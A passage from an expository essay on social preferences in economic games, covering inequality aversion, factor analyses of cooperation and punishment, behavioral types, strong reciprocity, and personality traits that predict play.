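own payoff + w × other's payoff.

A second person cares about her own payoff and, with weight γ, about the total. She maximizes own payoff + γ × (own + other's), which is (1 + γ) × own + γ × other's. Dividing by 1 + γ does not change which option she prefers, so she chooses like an altruist who gives the other's payoff a weight of w = γ ÷ (1 + γ). If γ is 1, she makes the same choices as an altruist who values another's euro at half of her own. Only someone who pays more than the other player receives, as in the second row of the table,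 shows altruism that a concern for the total can't explain.

### A theory with two parameters

The best-known formal account of fairness in these games is the theory of inequality aversion that Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt published in 1999. For a player who receives x while the other receives y, utility is

U = x − α × max(y − x, 0) − β × max(x − y, 0).

Alpha (α) is how much the player dislikes each euro she is behind, and beta (β) is how much she dislikes each euro she is ahead. At most one of these penalties applies at a time. A selfish player has α = β = 0.

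Take a responder in an ultimatum game over 10 euros who receives an offer s of less than half. If she accepts, she gets s and the proposer gets 10 − s, so she is behind by 10 − 2s and her utility is s − α(10 − 2s). If she rejects, both get nothing and her utility is 0. She therefore rejects when

α > s ÷ (10 − 2s).

For an offer of 2, the threshold is 2 ÷ 6, or 1/3. It is 1/8 for an offer of 1, 3/4 for an offer of 3 and 2 for an offer of 4, and no value of α leads her to reject an equal split. Beta does not appear because the responder is never ahead. (Retaliation or spite could lead to the same rejections.)

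A dictator who gives away g of her 10 euros, up to half, is ahead by 10 − 2g. Her utility is

10 − g − β(10 − 2g) = 10(1 − β) + (2β − 1)g.

Each euro she gives, up to an equal split, changes her utility by 2β − 1. She therefore gives half if β is above 1/2 and nothing if it is below. She never gives more than half, because that would cost her money and put her behind. Gifts between nothing and half are common, but the theory can explain one, such as a gift of 3 euros, only if the giver's β is exactly 1/2.

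Rejecting low offers thus depends on α, and giving depends on β. The equation doesn't link the two, so a person may hate being behind and be happy to be ahead. A battery that includes both decisions should therefore have at least two dimensions, unless α and β are correlated across people. Fehr and Schmidt assumed that they are positively correlated and that nobody minds being ahead more than being behind. They couldn't check either assumption, because the experiments they drew on had not measured both parameters in the same people.

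### The theory tested on individuals

Blanco, Engelmann and Normann measured both α and β in *A within-subject analysis of other-regarding preferences* (2011). They had 72 people at Royal Holloway, none of them economists, play four two-player games without learning any results until the end. Responders in an ultimatum game over £20 stated which offers they would accept, which gives α. Measuring β required a new dictator game, because the usual one shows only whether β is above or below 1/2. Dictators chose 21 times between keeping all £20 and an equal split that ranged from nothing each to £20 each. Someone who first prefers the equal split at £12 each is indifferent at about £11.50, so her β is 1 − 11.5 ÷ 20 = 0.425.

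Among the 61 people whose answers gave clear values, α (how much a person minds being behind) and β (how much they mind being ahead) correlated at −0.03, and 23 people minded being ahead more than being behind. Blanco and colleagues then used each person's α and β to predict her other decisions, including those in a public goods game, where every pound contributed paid £0.70 to each player, and a prisoner's dilemma, where the second player responded to the first player's choice. If the first player cooperated, the second could earn £17 by defecting instead of £14 by cooperating, but defecting left the first player £10 behind, with £7. The second player should therefore cooperate only if 14 > 17 − 10β, which means β above 0.3.

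| Decision | People predicted to make it | People who made it | Rate among those predicted to | Rate among the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offers half in the ultimatum game | 33 | 29 | 18 of 33 (55%) | 11 of 26 (42%) |
| Contributes nothing to the public good | 20 | 17 | 7 of 20 (35%) | 10 of 41 (24%) |
| Cooperates as first mover | 30 | 21 | 10 of 30 (33%) | 11 of 31 (35%) |
| Cooperates as second mover after cooperation | 41 | 23 | 19 of 41 (46%) | 4 of 20 (20%) |

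In the first three rows, the theory does well for the group, as the predicted and observed numbers do not differ significantly. But the people counted in the two numbers were mostly different. Of the 20 people whose β was too low for them to contribute anything, according to the theory, 13 contributed. In the last row the pattern is reversed. Far fewer people cooperated than the theory predicts, but those with a high β were more likely to cooperate. Blanco and colleagues conclude that inequality aversion captures different motives in different games, and that these motives are only weakly correlated within a person.

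Sixty-one people is a small sample for that conclusion. The 95% interval around the correlation of −0.03 runs from about −0.28 to 0.22, so it includes correlations as large as the Norwegian one between giving and contributing. Each parameter also comes from one set of answers at one sitting, and noise in either would pull the measured correlation toward zero.

The parameters aren't pure measures of fairness either. Blanco and colleagues show that a concern for total welfare with weight γ changes what their method measures:

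measured α = (α − γ) ÷ (1 + 2γ), measured β = (β + γ) ÷ (1 + 2γ).

Someone whose true α and β are both 0.4 and whose γ is 0.2 would appear to have an α of 0.14 and a β of 0.43. These measured values already include the effect of γ, so knowing γ separately would not improve predictions for two-player games. But it matters for interpreting α as a dislike of being behind.

The same data contain a pattern that the theory does not explain. Blanco and colleagues report 15 correlations among six decisions, of which 13 are positive and the other two are both −0.03, which is close to a positive manifold. Repaying cooperation as second mover had the strongest correlations with other decisions, at 0.49 with ultimatum offers, 0.43 with first-mover cooperation, 0.41 with public goods contributions and 0.34 with β. Nine people offered half in the ultimatum game, contributed at least half in the public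 goods game, and cooperated as both first and second mover. Eleven were uncooperative in all four decisions. If these decisions were unrelated, about 8 people in total would have been so consistent, instead of 20.

Positive reciprocity therefore seems more closely tied to cooperative behavior in this sample than a dislike of inequality is. Its link with trust may come from beliefs, since people who would repay cooperation tend to expect the same of others, which gives them a selfish reason to cooperate first. Blanco and colleagues suggest that the consistent cooperators follow a norm of being generous while demanding generosity from others, which inequality aversion does not capture. Inequality aversion predicts a low α among people who cooperate first, but the consistent cooperators' α was, if anything, higher than average.

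### Larger batteries

Factor analysis can look for distinct motives without assuming a theory of them. In *The Structure of Human Prosociality* (2016), Böckler, Tusche and Singer gave 14 measures to a sample of 187 adults and to a separate sample of 142. The measures included dictator, trust and punishment games, donations to charities, questionnaires, and a computer game in which players steer through a maze and can spend their own keys to open another player's path. Parallel analysis of the first sample indicated four components, which together accounted for 49% of the variance.

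The altruism component combined quite different kinds of task: helping in the maze game (loading 0.67), dictator gifts (0.60), trust (0.42), donations (0.34) and hypothetical choices about sharing with other people. Another component, which Böckler and colleagues call "norm motivated", consisted almost entirely of punishment. They also assigned positive reciprocity to it, measured as how much more a player helped those who had helped her. But positive reciprocity had a loading of just 0.20, and the four components together explained only about 10% of its variance. The questionnaires formed a separate component. People's scores on the four components were uncorrelated.

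The remaining component, strategic giving, is largely an artifact. Its main measure subtracts what a person gave as a dictator from what she gave under threat of punishment, so it correlates negatively with dictator gifts by construction (−0.51 in the first sample). A correction to *The Structure of Human Prosociality* reported that the confirmatory model had produced standardized weights above 1, a sign of an improper solution. It offered two repaired models, one of which dropped the strategic factor and kept the other three. *Distinct mental trainings differentially affect altruistically motivated, norm motivated, and self-reported prosocial behaviour* (Böckler, Tusche and colleagues, 2018) used those three factors in a nine-month training study and found them stable over time. The trainings also affected the three differently, which is harder to reconcile with a single underlying trait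 than low correlations are, since noise can produce low correlations but not selective change.

Chapman, Dean and colleagues (2023), in *Econographics*, drew the boundaries elsewhere. They measured 21 economic behaviors in a representative sample of 1,000 American adults, asking many of the questions twice so that they could correct for measurement error. Six components summarized all 21. The eight social measures among them formed three groups:

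- Generosity: dictator gifts, transfers by trustors, and what trustees returned after the smallest and after the largest transfer.
- Punishment: paying to punish a trustee who kept everything, and paying to punish a trustor who had sent everything.
- Inequality aversion: what people would forgo to avoid having less than another person, and to avoid having more.

Correlations within the generosity group ranged from 0.34 to 0.86, well above those in New Zealand or Norway, probably in part because of the correction for error. Altruism, trust and reciprocity do not separate here. However, two of the four measures come from the same role in the same game, so the group contains only three distinct decisions. McAuliffe and colleagues studied the same three, and a one-factor model will almost always fit three scores. The trust game in *Econographics* also doubled both the money sent and the money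 returned. A concern for total welfare therefore favors returning money as well as sending it, so the choice to return money cannot separate that concern from reciprocity.

The two batteries also measured trust differently. Böckler and colleagues took the amount each person sent to a human trustee and subtracted the amount that person was willing to risk on a computer's decision. This difference barely correlated with dictator gifts (0.14 in one sample and −0.01 in the other). Subtracting removes the effect of willingness to take risks, but the difference between two single choices contains the noise in both. The weak correlations could mean that trust is a separate motive or that this is a poor measure of it.

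The clearest separation in *Econographics* is between generosity and inequality aversion. Theories in which people care only about final payoffs, including Fehr and Schmidt's, predict that generous people dislike having more than others, but Chapman and colleagues did not find that relation. When they analyzed all 21 measures jointly, dislike of inequality instead went together with one form of risk aversion, perhaps because a person who doesn't know which position she will occupy faces more risk in an unequal group. This suggests that part of what looks like a moral preference for equality may be a general dislike of spread-out payoffs.

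Chapman and colleagues found that the two kinds of inequality aversion were correlated, whereas Blanco and colleagues found α and β unrelated in the British data. The difference may be due to method. Blanco and colleagues inferred α from rejected offers, so anger at a stingy proposer would raise it. Chapman and colleagues asked about both kinds of inequality in much the same way, and similar questions tend to produce similar answers, so their result does not show that the two aversions are one motive.

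### Types instead of dimensions

All of these analyses assume that people differ by degrees, but people might instead belong to a few types, each with its own rule for choosing. *Humans display a reduced set of consistent behavioral phenotypes in dyadic games* (Poncela-Casasnovas, Gutiérrez-Roig and colleagues, 2016) looked for such types among 541 visitors to a fair in Barcelona. Players earned 10 points each if both cooperated and 5 each if both defected. If only one cooperated, the defector earned between 5 and 15 points and the cooperator between 0 and 10, depending on the game.

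These two numbers determine the game. If exploiting a cooperator pays more than 10 and being exploited pays less than 5, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. In a snowdrift game only the first condition holds, and in a stag hunt only the second. In a harmony game neither holds, so cooperating is always best for both players. The researchers calculated how often each person cooperated in each of the four games and used an algorithm to group people with similar rates. It produced five groups. The last three columns of the table show how often a person who followed her group's rule perfectly would cooperate.

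| Type | Share | Rule | Prisoner's dilemma | Snowdrift | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Envious | 30% | Cooperate only if the other player cannot end up ahead | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pessimist | 21% | Choose the option with the better worst case | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Optimist | 20% | Choose the option with the better best case | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Trustful | 17% | Always cooperate | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Undefined | 12% | Choose more or less at random | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

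Two of these types, optimists and pessimists, are not prosocial in any of the senses above. They respond to what they themselves could win or lose, yet optimists account for nearly half of the cooperation these rules predict in the stag hunt. Envious players give up money in some harmony games to avoid falling behind, as someone with a high α might.

Such types would produce correlated scores. In a population with these shares and rules, cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma correlates at 0.55 with cooperation in the snowdrift game and at 0.57 with cooperation in the stag hunt, because trustful players cooperate in all three games and envious players in none. The snowdrift game and the stag hunt correlate at only 0.05, because pessimists and optimists make opposite choices in them. A single factor can't reproduce these correlations, although all three are positive and might suggest a cooperative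 disposition. The prisoner's dilemma would need a squared loading of λ² = 0.55 × 0.57 ÷ 0.05 = 6.3, and a squared loading can't exceed 1.

Correlations between games can't distinguish two types of people from a single dimension. Suppose that half the population is generous and half selfish, that the generous half averages one standard deviation higher in every game, and that scores within each half are unrelated. Every pair of games then correlates at 0.25 ÷ 1.25 = 0.20. The one-factor model fits these correlations perfectly, because its equations allow F to have just two values, one for each type. More generally, if scores are unrelated within types, k types produce correlations that k − 1 factors can reproduce, so two factors might reflect two motives or three types of people.

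To show that types exist, researchers need evidence that few people fall between them, and the Barcelona grouping provides little. The algorithm divides any data into as many groups as the user requests, even if people are spread evenly. Poncela-Casasnovas and colleagues chose five groups using an index that can't be calculated for a single group, so it can't show whether the data should be grouped at all. Each person also made only about 15 choices, or three or four per game, so only a few cooperation rates were possible in each game, which may make people look more clustered than they are.

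The algorithm grouped people only by their average cooperation in each game. Within the harmony games, however, the envious players mostly cooperated when the other player could not end up ahead of them and defected when the other player could. This pattern is a better argument for types, because grouping people by their averages would not by itself produce it.

Bruhin, Fehr and Schunk (2019) compared types with individual differences more directly. They estimated how much people value another player's payoff when ahead and when behind, and how far this depends on the other's earlier kindness or unkindness. They found three types, which they call strongly altruistic, moderately altruistic and behindness averse, and people's types were stable over time. Knowing someone's type improved predictions of what they would do in other games, while estimating their individual parameters added little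 or nothing. The two altruistic types differ mainly in how much weight they give to other people's payoffs, which a single dimension could describe quite well. The behindness-averse minority does not fit on the same scale, because its members are largely selfish when ahead but will pay to reduce another's lead.

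## Punishment, retaliation and spite as separate dispositions

Economists call any payment that lowers another player's payoff costly punishment, whatever the motive. Bruhin, Fehr and Schunk's behindness-averse players punish to reduce another player's lead over them, but there are at least three other motives. A player may want to enforce a norm, such as equal division, even when its violation didn't harm her. She may want to retaliate against someone who treated her badly, which is called negative reciprocity. Or she may be spiteful, and pay to make another person worse off without provocation or later gain.

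Peysakhovich and colleagues found that punishment decisions form a factor separate from cooperation. Their result doesn't show whether people who score high on this factor punish to defend cooperation, to retaliate or because they enjoy other people's losses.

### Games that separate the motives

All four motives can lead a responder to reject a low offer in the ultimatum game, but changing the rules removes some of them. The table shows which motives give a player a reason to make each choice.

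| Choice | Norm enforcement | Retaliation | Reducing a disadvantage | Spite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reject 2 of 10 euros in an ultimatum game | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reject 2 of 10 when the proposer had no fairer option | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Pay to punish a selfish dictator as an observer | Yes | No | If the observer has less than the dictator | Yes |
| Pay 1 euro to take 1 euro from a free rider | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
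| Pay to punish someone who contributed more than oneself | No | No | No | Yes |
| Pay to destroy the money of a stranger who has done nothing and has no more than oneself | No | No | No | Yes |
| Reject 2 of 10 when the proposer keeps his 8 anyway | No | No | No | No |

The second row describes a mini-ultimatum game, in which the proposer chooses between only two splits. Suppose he offers 2 and keeps 8. The offer is unkind if his alternative was an equal split, but it is the kinder option if his alternative was to keep all 10. Accepting the offer gives the same payoffs in both cases, and so does rejecting it. A responder who cares only about inequality therefore treats the two offers alike, while one who wants to retaliate rejects the offer only when the alternative was an equal split.

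Third-party punishment rules out retaliation as a motive, because the observer has lost nothing, but it doesn't always isolate norm enforcement. In the version Claessens and colleagues used in New Zealand, three players start with 100 points. If one takes from another, the victim falls to 50 and the taker rises to 130, which leaves the observer 30 points behind the taker. Each point the observer spends removes five of the taker's. If she spends six, he drops to 100 and she keeps 94, so the gap narrows to six points. Someone who merely dislikes being behind would therefore also have a reason to punish.

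In the last row, the impunity game, a rejection costs the proposer nothing. It punishes nobody and widens the gap between the players, so none of the four motives explains it. Yet people do reject unfair offers in this game. *Rejection of unfair offers can be driven by negative emotions* (2012) cites experiments by Toshio Yamagishi and colleagues in which people turned down unfair offers even when this increased the inequality. Anger could explain this, as could a refusal to accept an inferior position. How much emotion matters is disputed. *Social preferences trump emotions in human responses to unfair offers* favors the view that people reject because they prefer the outcome, not because anger overrides their preferences.

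### The strong reciprocity thesis

Many economists and evolutionary theorists have expected cooperation and punishment to go together, because of a theory called strong reciprocity. Weber, Weisel and Gächter (2018), in *Dispositional free riders do not free ride on punishment*, set out its assumptions, which come to four claims:

1. Some people cooperate with others who cooperate, even when they will never meet again and have nothing to gain.
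2. Some people pay to punish free riders under the same conditions.
3. The people who do the first are also the people who do the second.
4. Their punishment sustains cooperation that would otherwise decay, because conditional cooperators stop contributing when free riders exploit them.

Only the third claim matters for a general factor. The argument for it is that punishment is itself a kind of public good. If a fine persuades a free rider to contribute, everyone in the group benefits, but only the punisher has paid to impose it. A person who won't contribute to the common pot should therefore also leave the punishing to others. Several economic models assume this by giving each person a single number for reciprocity, which sets both how she rewards kindness and how she responds to unkindness. Evolutionary models often include people who neither cooperate nor punish, people who only cooperate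 and people who do both, but omit people who punish without cooperating.

Punishment could sustain cooperation even if the punishers are not themselves cooperative. As Weber and colleagues point out, a free rider who fears a fine has the same reason to contribute whoever imposes it.

In older experiments, the players who contributed most also did most of the punishing, which seemed to link punishment with cooperativeness. But some of those contributors may have been selfish players avoiding a fine, and a conditional cooperator who expects others to contribute little may contribute nothing. A proper test has to measure the disposition to cooperate separately from contributions in the game with punishment.

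### Rejection and generosity in the same people

*Rejection of unfair offers in the ultimatum game* (Yamagishi, Horita and colleagues, 2012) compared the same people's decisions in ultimatum, dictator, trust and prisoner's dilemma games. Their tendency to reject unfair offers did not correlate with their prosocial behavior in the other games, including how much they repaid a trustor. Yamagishi and colleagues also asked participants about their choices afterwards, and concluded that people reject unfair offers to avoid having an inferior status imposed on them.

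If generosity and rejection have a correlation of zero, they may be unrelated, or both the most and the least generous people may reject more often than those in between. Brañas-Garza, Espín and colleagues (2014), in *Fair and unfair punishers coexist in the Ultimatum Game*, found the second pattern. They had 754 adults from one city and 623 university students divide €20 as dictators and, as responders, state which offers they would accept. In both samples, people who gave half as dictators and people who gave nothing were each more likely to reject every unequal offer than people who gave an amount in between.

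| | City adults | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected every offer below half | 45% | 19% |
| Of these, gave half as dictators | 70% | 72% |
| Of these, gave nothing as dictators | 17% | 15% |

About 8% of the adults and 3% of the students demanded an equal split but gave nothing themselves. Brañas-Garza and colleagues call this combination "an unequivocal symptom of competitive spite", reasoning that a purely selfish person would also give nothing but would accept any positive offer.

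That goes too far, because in Fehr and Schmidt's theory, someone who hates being behind (high α) and doesn't mind being ahead (β of zero) would make exactly these choices. She would need an α above 2 to reject €8 out of €20, which is a strong aversion but doesn't require any wish to harm people who have done nothing to her. A selfish person who angers easily would make the same choices. The experiment shows that people who reject low offers differ greatly in generosity, but it can't separate spite from the other reasons for rejecting.

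Yamagishi, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Behavioural Differences and Neural Substrates of Altruistic and Spiteful Punishment*, tried to make that separation by adding a third-party punishment game. They combined the choices of 453 adults from the Tokyo suburbs in seven other games, including dictator games and prisoner's dilemmas, into one prosociality score with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of about 1. The table gives each group's average score. The figure for people who neither rejected nor punished is calculated from the other averages in the article.

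| | Punished as an observer | Did not punish as an observer |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected at least one unfair offer | 0.35 (144 people) | −0.33 (119 people) |
| Rejected none | 0.53 (61 people) | −0.29 (129 people) |

Paying to punish as an observer correlates with prosociality at about 0.35, while rejecting unfair offers correlates with it at only about 0.03. In all, 119 people rejected offers but didn't punish as observers. The researchers classed them as spiteful punishers, partly because they behaved selfishly in the other games, but they were hardly more selfish than the 129 people who punished nobody. We would expect this if rejection depended on a disposition to retaliate that was unrelated to generosity, and it gives no particular reason to call the rejecters spiteful.

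The researchers gave two more reasons for the label. Compared with people who punished in both games, the 119 said they would be more satisfied with exploiting a cooperative partner. They also had, on average, a larger left caudate nucleus. This brain region is involved in processing rewards, and the researchers took its larger size as a sign that the 119 anticipate pleasure from seeing the target suffer. The difference in volume was only just significant (p-values of 0.035 to 0.044, from three ways of measuring the same brains), and the researchers acknowledge that nobody has directly shown that a larger caudate means a stronger response when punishing.

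The observers' results give strong reciprocity some support, since the people who paid to punish on a stranger's behalf were also more generous. This is hard to reconcile with the New Zealand data, in which most correlations between cooperative and punishing decisions were negative or not significant. The Tokyo researchers recorded whether people punished at all and used a score from seven games, which may have revealed a relation that is hard to detect in single decisions. Third-party punishment may also mean different things in different populations.

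Brethel-Haurwitz, Stoycos and colleagues (2016), in *Is costly punishment altruistic?*, recruited people who had shown extraordinary altruism in real life. If rejecting unfair offers were a form of altruism, these people should have done it more often than a comparison group, but they did not.

### Free riders who punish

Weber and colleagues tested the third claim most directly. They first sorted students in Nottingham into conditional cooperators (49% in the first experiment) and free riders (27%), leaving out the rest. They used the same kind of questions as Mullett and colleagues. Because the students answered for every possible average contribution by the others, pessimism about other people could not affect the sorting.

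The students then played a public goods game once, with new partners. Without punishment, conditional cooperators contributed an average of 7.4 tokens out of 20 and free riders 1.9. With punishment, free riders contributed nearly as much as conditional cooperators, as both strong reciprocity and self-interest predict.

The two groups also punished similarly, which neither theory predicts. The next table shows how many of those who met a lower contributor paid to punish. The group sizes are inferred from the percentages and test statistics in the article.

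| Loss to the target per unit spent | Conditional cooperators who punished | Free riders who punished |
|---|---|---|
| 2 units (first experiment) | 44% of 39 | 57% of 7 |
| 3 units (second experiment) | 60% of 62 | 71% of 17 |
| 1 unit (second experiment) | 29% of 56 | 39% of 23 |

Each row has too few free riders to support a firm conclusion. Across all rows combined, free riders were about 11 percentage points more likely to punish, with a 95% interval from 4 points less likely to 27 points more likely. Strong reciprocity implies that free riders should be much less likely to punish, and the interval excludes a difference that large.

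The last row also gives evidence about motives. When each unit spent removes only one unit from the other player, punishment cannot narrow the gap between them. Some players in both groups still paid to punish, which points to retaliation or norm enforcement. Both groups spent about twice as much when each unit removed three. Players may have spent more because they disliked being behind, or because punishment was cheaper, since a retaliator also does more harm for the same money.

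The design leaves out free riders who continued to give nothing, because a player can meet a lower contributor only if she has contributed something herself. The result therefore applies only to free riders who contributed once punishment was possible. Weber and colleagues think that these people, like cooperators, became angry when others gave less than they did. Reported anger rose with the shortfall in much the same way in both groups.

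### Can one be changed without the other?

If cooperation and punishment come from the same disposition, anything that strengthens it should increase both. Chierchia, Parianen Lesemann and colleagues (2017), in *Caring Cooperators and Powerful Punishers*, tested this with 198 people in Leipzig. They told one group that they would soon spend ten minutes with puppies being trained as therapy dogs, to make them feel caring. They told a second group that a personality test had picked them to lead a project and evaluate their subordinates, to make them feel powerful. A control group expected to read a text aloud. Everyone played a series of economic games while waiting for these events, which never took place.

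The behaviors formed two clusters based on their correlations. One contained gifts, donations, both roles in the trust game, ultimatum offers, contributions to a public good, helping in a maze game and restraint in using a common resource. The other contained second-party and third-party punishment, rejections in the ultimatum and impunity games, and behavior in a game in which players profit by entering a market that others avoid. Behaviors in different clusters were mostly uncorrelated or negatively correlated. In the final analysis of 12 scores, two practically uncorrelated factors accounted for 33% of the variance.

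Rejections in the impunity game loaded at 0.44 on the punishment factor. Since those rejections can't hurt the proposer, the factor partly measures a refusal to accept bad treatment, even when refusing punishes no one.

The inductions had the following effects on people's factor scores, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Comparison | Cooperation | Punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Care minus control | 0.47 (0.12 to 0.83) | −0.23 (−0.60 to 0.13) |
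| Power minus control | 0.24 (−0.11 to 0.58) | 0.13 (−0.23 to 0.49) |
| Power minus care | −0.24 (−0.58 to 0.10) | 0.36 (0.00 to 0.73) |

Care increased cooperation, and the interval for its effect on punishment excludes an increase of similar size. This is good evidence against a single disposition behind both. The result for power is much weaker than the article's title suggests. People who felt powerful punished significantly more than the caring group but not the control group, and nearly two-thirds of their difference from the caring group came from that group punishing less than the control group. So the experiment shows that care moved one cluster and left the other alone, but it shows no clear effect of power on either.

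*Cooperation across multiple game theoretical paradigms is increased by fear* (Chierchia, Parianen Lesemann and colleagues, 2021) reports a companion experiment that frightened 56 people with the prospect of a simulated job interview and angered another 56 with unfair criticism of an essay they had written. The same two factors appeared, but this is not an independent replication because both experiments used the same control group of 63 people.

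Frightened people cooperated more than angry people (a difference of 0.45), but neither group differed significantly from the controls. The difference came from people with selfish values, and there were only 16 of them in the fear group and 17 in the anger group. Neither emotion affected punishment. The result for anger is surprising because Weber and colleagues found that angrier players spent more on punishing. The players in that study were angry at the person they could punish, whereas the Leipzig participants were angry at an essay reviewer who had no part in the games. General anger may not be enough to make people punish.

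Two weeks after the games, participants also completed an online questionnaire that measured prosocial values by asking them to divide points between themselves and others. Those with prosocial values had scored 0.60 higher on the cooperation factor, but their punishment scores did not differ detectably from those of selfish participants.

### Surveys and differences between societies

Researchers at SOEP, a long-running survey of German households, developed a set of questions about how people respond to favors and insults. Only two factors appeared consistently, one for returning favors (positive reciprocity) and one for retaliating (negative reciprocity), and the main survey kept six questions covering those two. The two factors could still be correlated, but if people had a single tendency to repay others in kind, one factor would have been enough.

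The Global Preferences Survey, which Falk and colleagues published in 2018, likewise measures negative reciprocity separately from altruism, trust and positive reciprocity. The answers may not reflect what people do when money is at stake, and how closely they do may vary by country. In *The Preference Survey Module*, Kosfeld and Sharafi (2023) therefore compared answers with play in the corresponding games in Tehran, outside the population in which Falk and colleagues had developed the questions.

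Differences between countries matter especially for antisocial punishment, in which players pay to punish people who cooperated. Weber and colleagues observed little of it in Nottingham. But Brañas-Garza and colleagues, citing a comparison of societies by Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), warn that the balance between prosocial and antisocial punishers may vary dramatically between societies. Where low contributors do much of the punishing, and high contributors are among their targets, punishment will correlate negatively with cooperation. A near-zero correlation among British or German students may therefore reflect the local mix of punishers more than a general human tendency.

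Even in Nottingham, free riders reported more anger than conditional cooperators did at group members who had contributed more than they had, although they did not punish them significantly more. In New Zealand, people who favored hierarchy between social groups cooperated less and punished both defectors and cooperators slightly more. Claessens and colleagues suggest that punishment in anonymous one-shot games may reflect a desire to get ahead of others. A concern for norms could also explain why people punish defectors, but not why they punish cooperators.

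### One dimension, two or three

The simplest model of altruism can accommodate spite too: w, the value a player puts on another's euro relative to one of her own, is positive for an altruist, zero for a selfish player and negative for a spiteful one. If paying 1 euro destroys k euros of someone else's, she will do it when

w < −1 ÷ k.

At a rate of three to one, that means a w below −1/3. She will reject an offer of 2 out of 10 euros when 2 + 8w is negative, which means w is below −1/4. In Fehr and Gächter's public goods game, a contributed token costs her 0.6 and gives the three others 1.2 between them, so she contributes when w is above 1/2. People must differ in more than w, because if that were the only difference, nobody who contributed voluntarily would ever punish or reject. About 70% of the people who rejected every unequal offer in Brañas-Garza and colleagues' samples had given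 away half their money as dictators, and a good share of Weber and colleagues' conditional cooperators paid to punish.

A model with two dimensions can explain most of these results. Each person has a baseline weight w, which applies to people who have done nothing to her, and a second number for how far that weight falls when someone treats her or others badly. A person with a high baseline and a large drop gives generously and punishes free riders. A person with a baseline of zero and a large drop free rides but still punishes, as some people in Nottingham did. If the two numbers are unrelated across people, cooperation and provoked punishment will be roughly uncorrelated, as in most of these experiments. The Tokyo observers are the main exception. Their behavior could mean that more generous people are also more sensitive to wrongs against others, but not to wrongs against themselves.

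In this model, negative reciprocity is separate from prosociality, but spite is the low end of prosociality, below selfishness. Spite would need a third dimension if some people gave generously to strangers and also paid to hurt strangers who had done nothing, or if people differed in how much unprovoked harm they did in ways that their giving could not predict. Most batteries of games can't detect either pattern. A dictator with a w of zero and one with a w of −1/2 both give nothing, so giving games cannot distinguish selfish people from spiteful ones. The punishment scores in the New Zealand factor analysis came from decisions about defectors, takers and low offers, all of which involve provocation.

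The Leipzig battery included a direct measure of spite, a money-burning game in which players could pay to reduce other people's earnings. The researchers dropped it from the final analysis because its loadings on the two factors changed with whether people felt caring, powerful or neither. Before they dropped it, three of their six statistical criteria had supported a third factor, but that factor explained only about 5% more of the variance, so they kept two. One unstable score could not have identified a spite factor anyway. As with cooperation, testing for one would take at least four different tasks, each giving players the chance to harm someone who has not provoked them.

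## Which personality traits predict play in economic games

The evidence so far comes from comparing games with one another. Personality questionnaires allow a check from outside the games. Suppose that a single disposition F lies behind every game, as in the one-factor model, and that a trait correlates with F at c but has nothing to do with the error terms. Its correlation with game i is then

c × λᵢ.

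A second trait that correlates with F at d will correlate with the same game at d × λᵢ. Dividing the first trait's correlation with the game by the second's cancels the loading and leaves c ÷ d, which is the same in every game. So if honesty predicts dictators' gifts twice as well as trust does, it must also predict contributions to a public good twice as well as trust does. Noise in a game does not change this ratio, because it weakens every trait's correlation with that game by the same factor.

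### Two models of personality

Psychologists most often describe personality with the Big Five traits: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness to experience. A newer model, HEXACO, has six: honesty-humility, emotionality, extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness and openness. To measure the traits in either model, people usually rate how well each statement in a list describes them.

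The Big Five personality model groups prosocial tendencies into one broad trait, agreeableness, while HEXACO divides them between honesty-humility and its own version of agreeableness. Honesty-humility is the tendency to treat others fairly even when one could exploit them without suffering retaliation. HEXACO agreeableness is the tendency to be patient and forgiving with people who have behaved badly instead of retaliating. One statement used to measure it is "I rarely hold a grudge, even against people who have badly wronged me".

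Small studies of these traits gave contradictory results for years. In *Interactions between personality and institutions in cooperative behaviour in humans*, Schroeder, Nettle and McElreath (2015) reviewed experiments in which neuroticism was associated with larger contributions to a public good, with defection in a prisoner's dilemma, or with neither. They suggested three possible reasons: journals may have published chance findings, many psychologists had used hypothetical money, and a trait may matter under some rules and not others. Their own experiment, which compared a public goods game with and without punishment, supports the third. Extraverts tended to switch from free riding to cooperating once punishment was possible, while agreeable people contributed more at first in both versions.

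### Traits need room to show

Thielmann, Spadaro and Balliet (2020), in *Personality and Prosocial Behavior*, turned the idea that rules matter into a general account. On their view, a trait shows in a game only if the game gives it an opening, which they call an affordance. They list four:

- Exploitation: a player can gain at someone else's expense, which gives room to traits such as honesty-humility.
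- Reciprocity: a player can respond to what someone else has done, which gives room to forgiveness or aggression.
- Dependence under uncertainty: a player's earnings depend on choices she can't yet see, so her beliefs about other people matter.
- Temporal conflict: a selfish choice now may cost the player later, which gives room to self-control.

A game's payoffs further narrow which traits should predict play. For example, someone who dislikes inequality has a reason to give money as a dictator but, as noted earlier, not to send it as a trustor. A narcissist who receives a low ultimatum offer can gain money by accepting it or avoid falling behind the proposer by rejecting it, so the account predicts no overall relation between narcissism and rejecting low offers.

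Thielmann and colleagues combined 3,523 correlations between personality traits and play in economic games, drawn from 770 studies with 152,077 participants. The correlations covered 51 traits and six games, and more than half had never been published. Averaged over all the games, each trait's correlation with play was between −0.18 and 0.26.

The next table gives results by game from the *Supplemental Materials* to the meta-analysis. Social dilemmas here are prisoner's dilemmas, public goods games and commons dilemmas. In a commons dilemma, players take from a shared resource that partly regrows. For ultimatum responders, the prosocial choice is to accept, so a positive correlation means that people higher in the trait reject fewer offers. Trust propensity is a general willingness to trust others, and Machiavellianism is a cynical, manipulative pursuit of one's own gain.

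| Decision | Room for | Honesty-humility | HEXACO agreeableness | Big Five agreeableness | Trust propensity | Machiavellianism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dictator's gift | Exploitation | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.13 | −0.20 |
| Trustee's return | Exploitation, some reciprocity | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.11 | −0.20 |
| Social dilemmas, played once | Exploitation, uncertainty | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.15 | −0.16 |
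| Trustor's transfer | Uncertainty, some exploitation | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.16 | −0.16 |
| Ultimatum proposer's offer | Uncertainty, temporal conflict, some exploitation | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.04 | −0.04 |
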